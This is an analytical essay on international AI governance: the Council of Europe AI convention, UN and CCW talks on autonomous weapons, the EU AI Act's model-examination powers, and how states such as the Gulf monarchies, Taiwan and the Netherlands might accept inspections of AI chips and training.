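The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and private companies. A Conference of the Parties sets the format of the reports, discusses problems and can recommend how to interpret the rules, but it cannot visit or punish a country. Each party must also have an independent domestic body with the powers and staff to oversee compliance, which China's political system could hardly provide.

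Article 25 comes closest to an incident-reporting clause. The parties must exchange information "as appropriate" on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research and private companies. The article does not set a deadline or define an incident, so a government that reported nothing could usually say it had not considered a report appropriate.

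The convention's exemptions remove most of what an AI arms-control agreement would cover. The convention does not apply to national defence at all. A party need not apply the rules to activities that protect its national security, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The convention therefore wouldn't normally cover a large training run, even one by a private company.

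Governments also have a lot of freedom in how they apply the convention to companies. They can apply its principles to private developers directly, as the EU and Norway have chosen to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a party can rely on laws it already has, and even non-binding guidance may count as a measure. Two parties could therefore both report truthfully while doing very different things.

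### Why so few have ratified it

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced at a ministerial meeting in Moldova. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

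The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Its 27 states are members, but none has signed individually, so the three must come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed. Even if enough signatories had ratified the day after the October count, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until February 2027.

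In theory, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could provide the four ratifications still needed. The treaty would then be in force without binding the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan, all of which have signed it. Entry into force will be a poor sign of the treaty's importance unless some larger states have ratified it.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian financial newspaper, discusses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting human rights when it signs. Ratification takes parliamentary time and legal checks. Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties will also start developing shared expectations about what compliance means.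 Governments may be wary of even that mild scrutiny, though after only two years, ordinary bureaucratic delay would look the same.

Among the Council's members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. All but Monaco are among the Council's less democratic members, so regime type may have some influence. The absence of other non-democracies is much weaker evidence, because only the Council's members, the EU and the 11 other states that took part in the negotiations may sign before the treaty takes effect. Of those 11, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. China, India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies did not take part in the negotiations, so they will need an invitation, which requires the consent of every party.

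### Company reports, testing institutes and a UN panel

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow it through a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The questions cover how a company finds risks, tests and secures its models, and deals with incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them, and companies can decline to take part.

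Asking companies the same questions makes them easier to compare, and published answers give employees and journalists specific claims to dispute. But governments have agreed to almost nothing, since a G7 member would be in full compliance even if none of its companies replied.

The international network of AI safety institutes has more technical substance. Its members at the launch in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have tested models together to learn why teams get different results, for example when they ask the same questions in different languages. An audit clause would need such methods, because a government won't accept a failing grade from a foreign auditor if its own institute can't reproduce the result. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, and it now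 describes its work as measurement and evaluation.

Members don't have to show the network any models, and developers give the institutes access voluntarily. China was not a founding member, so the network has no experience with the hardest case, a test whose results two rivals must both trust.

The UN's AI arrangements include nearly every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss the findings. Neither covers military AI or can demand information from a state. The United States did not block the resolution, but in February 2026 it voted against the list of panel members, which passed 117 to 2. Since it was willing to oppose a panel that only writes reports, the United States is unlikely to let a similar UN body examine its companies.

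### Votes on military AI

The General Assembly voted on two military AI resolutions in December 2025. The first, which arranged informal talks in Geneva on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. These ten states include democracies, personal dictatorships and a monarchy, so regime type does little to explain the vote.

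The second resolution demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their own nuclear weapons, so they can't have been rejecting the principle. They may have disliked the text's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or objected to other states writing the rule for them. A state can refuse a commitment in one forum and accept it in another, so negotiators who look only at votes may miss commitments that states have already made.

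### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and some types of mine.

Support for new rules on lethal autonomous weapons has been broad for years. In 2023 a UN General Assembly committee approved a first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). India and Russia voted against it, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next month, 163 states backed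 a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, welcomed the vote in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The plan failed because the parties decide by consensus.

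States agreed that government experts will spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Procedural disputes also stopped the conference from reviewing how well states carry out the existing convention, which Nakamitsu found "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). States that can't agree to review how they carry out an existing convention will also have trouble agreeing to inspections under a new agreement.

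Support may have been almost as broad at the conference as in the October vote. The 163 votes in October came from 84 per cent of UN members. The convention has fewer members than the UN, and 100 countries would be about 78 per cent of its parties, so the gap of about 60 states doesn't show that states changed their minds. The voting rule did change. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that even Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one.

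Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it among themselves outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty requires annual reports and lets a majority of its parties send a fact-finding mission to a member suspected of a violation. The new treaty could copy both clauses, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, so the missions could not visit them.

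Even a willing state would be hard to inspect, because a software update could let a drone that now waits for a person's approval attack by itself. An audit is more realistic, since many states already review the legality of new weapons before using them. Outside experts could examine whether those reviews cover autonomy and whether they have ever led anyone to reject a weapon.

### The European Union's power to examine models

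The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power over advanced models than any international body has. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission.

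If documents don't settle whether a developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's online interface or by other technical means. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion would face a fine of up to $600 million. These powers have applied since August 2026.

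A voluntary code adds deadlines for incident reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, presumably because it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. In doing so, they agreed to report incidents to a foreign authority faster than federal law requires them to report to their own government.

These powers make an external inspectorate easier to set up in some ways. European officials are learning how to examine a model without leaking its secrets, and developers have got used to the idea that a public authority may ask to examine their models. EU governments have also accepted that a body above them can examine companies on their territory. An international agency could borrow the Commission's staff and methods.

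The EU might also argue that international inspectors would only repeat the Commission's work. It made a similar argument about nuclear safeguards. Its members had inspected one another's civilian nuclear material through a joint body, Euratom, since around 1960, and several refused to replace it with the IAEA when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries worried that this would leave Europeans inspecting themselves. Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings. The two agencies duplicated much of each other's work until 1992, when they agreed to share more of it.

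The argument that international checks would duplicate the Commission's work is weak for AI. The Commission examines models offered in Europe, but nobody has asked it to count chips or look for undeclared training runs. The Act excludes military and national-security uses, and it may not cover a model that a laboratory develops abroad and keeps for its own use. Above all, China would not rely on a European finding about a European company, just as the IAEA's members would not rely on Euratom's findings alone. An arrangement like the 1973 one would suit both sides. The Commission would do most of the work, and an international team would check a sample of it and join some evaluations.

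The Commission would need new legal authority to hand over what it learns, since the Act protects trade secrets. American developers supply most of the relevant models, and the US government might object if Europe passed information about them to an agency with Chinese staff.

### The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

The British, Japanese and South Korean governments all run institutes that test AI models, but the governments have different powers. Britain's institute is the largest and has examined many leading American models before release, always with the developer's agreement. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but contains no fines. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models and lets officials enter company premises. Its maximum fine, about $20,000, is negligible for a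 large developer.

All three countries would probably accept audits of their regulators and regular declarations. They already accept the most intrusive civilian nuclear inspections available to them, and they would gain more from learning about American and Chinese models than they would lose by disclosing information about their own. Britain also has unusual experience in balancing transparency against security. From 2007 it worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on ways for foreign inspectors to confirm the dismantling of a warhead without learning its design.

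South Korea and Japan would find training limits harder to accept. Both want national champions in AI, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that advanced chips need, so a limit would reduce those companies' sales. South Korea's consent would also matter because inspectors could estimate the world's output of AI chips by comparing chipmakers' figures with the memory companies' deliveries.

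China may not regard any of the three as neutral, because all are American allies. It might still accept their testers in mixed teams, or accept testers from Singapore, which belongs to the same network and has good relations with both China and the United States.

### India, Brazil and Russia

India and Brazil have both resisted nuclear rules that bind some states more than others. On AI, they agree that the UN should be at the centre of any global rules. BRICS, to which both belong, adopted this position in July 2025. The two countries have behaved differently over weapons.

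Brazil wants binding rules on autonomous weapons and was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating them in November. The rules would apply equally to all states, which Brazil has long demanded of the nuclear powers. The proposal would restrict Brazil little, since it is not a leading producer of such weapons, but it supports the view that Brazil objects more to unequal obligations than to obligations in general.

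India has rivals on two borders and wants autonomous weapons of its own. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on these weapons. It has preferred to keep the subject in the weapons convention, where it can take part in negotiations and, like any other party, block a decision. In February 2026 it hosted a global AI summit. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, supported the summit's declaration, which contained only voluntary commitments.

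India might accept a reporting duty that applied to all large developers in all countries. It would probably refuse an agreement that let the United States and China approve its training runs. Its nuclear record suggests it might change its mind if the reward included recognition as a leading AI power, though that would annoy Brazil.

Russia promotes universal rules for civilian AI but obstructs rules for weapons. It drafted an AI resolution with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, and a UN committee approved it in November 2026. Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN told the news agency RIA Novosti that the text calls for wider access to AI in developing countries and warns against its monopolisation by a few companies and states, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The resolution expressly excludes military uses.

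A UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's report. The United States and the EU objected. A plenary vote was due in December. The text was easy for the 79 states to support because it promises access to technology and creates no way to check on anyone.

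Russia has a clear interest in wider access to AI without weapons rules. It is well behind in frontier AI, and it relies heavily on drones in Ukraine, so weapons rules would limit its freedom of action. It might file declarations about civilian data centres if every other state did. Its suspension of New START makes American inspections unlikely while the war continues, and its diplomats have given no sign that they would prefer international inspectors.

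### Gulf monarchies and American chips

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the best available test of what a non-democratic state will accept in return for AI technology. Both want to become centres of AI computing and have money and cheap energy, but neither can make the chips.

The Emirates accepted conditions first, in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company chaired by the president's brother. G42 had been removing Chinese equipment from its systems, and the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement on security that they had worked out with the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president also joined G42's board, which gave an American company access to an Emirati one that few governments would grant a foreign official.

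In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements and said its export-control bureau would monitor compliance, but it did not publish the detailed terms. A related US programme, which has offered general approval to trusted foreign data centres since 2024, requires operators to report regularly and admit US officials for on-site reviews.

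The American officials can learn from satellites that the data centres exist. Even at the older H100's power consumption, 35,000 chips would draw about 35 megawatts, well above the level at which satellites reliably detect a site, and GB300s use more. Visits and reports help the officials find out whether chips have been moved to another country or are being rented by a Chinese company, which satellites can't detect.

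The limited number of chips approved also gives Washington some lasting influence. A plan reported in May 2025 would have let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and the November approval covered at most 7 per cent of that. A buyer that still hopes for the rest has a reason to keep to the terms after the first delivery. This partly solves the problem that a chip, unlike a flight permit, can't easily be withdrawn.

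The Emirates accepted an Additional Protocol in order to buy nuclear reactors, while Saudi Arabia had not brought one into force by early 2025. Yet companies in both countries accepted the chip conditions. When a state badly wants a technology, getting it seems to matter more than the state's general attitude towards inspectors.

The Gulf states have accepted foreign checks, but only of a narrow kind. The United States carries out the inspections while also supplying the chips and providing military protection, and the Gulf states have no right to inspect American data centres in return. The conditions are meant to keep chips from China, not to protect the public from dangerous models. Washington could change them with a single decision because no treaty fixes them. An international agency could ask for the same reports and site visits, but it could not offer access to chips in return unless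 the supplying states made their exports depend on its findings.

Gulf rulers who already have their chips on acceptable terms may see no reason to let in a second set of inspectors with wider interests under a future agreement. If the United States wants them to join a broader agreement, it would be wise to say so before it approves the remaining chips.

### States that make the tools and host the chips

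The Netherlands matters because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine costs well over $100 million and needs constant maintenance by ASML's engineers. The company therefore knows where its machines are, and an agency that wanted a list of factories able to make advanced AI chips could start with ASML's service records.

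The Dutch government has already given up sales by restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. Under American pressure, it has refused to license the most advanced ones for China since 2019, and it extended the controls to some older models in 2023. It also hosts the OPCW in The Hague and would probably have few objections to inspection in principle. Its main worry would be Chinese retaliation. When it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, in October 2025, China blocked exports of Nexperia's products, which disrupted car factories in Europe. The Dutch suspended their order the next month. They would find it much easier to share ASML's records under an agreement that China had signed than under one directed against China.

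Malaysia hosts a fast-growing cluster of data centres in Johor, next to Singapore, and many of them serve Chinese customers. American officials suspected that smugglers were sending Nvidia chips through the country to China. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of advanced American chips. It runs this system itself and has not agreed to international inspections.

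The permits cover chips that leave Malaysia, but not who uses the chips that stay. Under the American rules of November 2026 on Chinese access to overseas data centres, operators are asked who those users are. Inspections would need Malaysia's consent because the buildings are on its soil, but that might not be enough, since foreign companies own much of the equipment and would have their own secrets to protect. Malaysia trades heavily with both the United States and China, and would have good reason to prefer inspectors from an international body to American ones.

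Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but can't join most treaties, because China claims it and few governments recognise it as a state. This hasn't prevented nuclear inspections. Taiwan lost its place in the UN and the IAEA in 1971, but the agency has continued to inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. Taiwan later accepted the stronger measures of the Additional Protocol. The inspections mattered because Taiwan pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme until the United States forced it to stop in 1988.

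Taiwan has accepted audits in a similar way. It belongs to FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific under the name "Chinese Taipei", and evaluators from other members have graded its controls on money laundering. China belongs to the same body.

Taiwan would have strong reasons to admit AI inspectors to its chip factories. It depends on the United States for its defence, and inspections would give it a role in an agreement that mattered to the two largest powers. Its chipmakers would worry about exposing their production methods, so they might insist that inspectors count finished chips and stay out of the production areas. China would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA has avoided this objection by calling it "Taiwan, China" and dealing with it unofficially, which Beijing has tolerated for decades.
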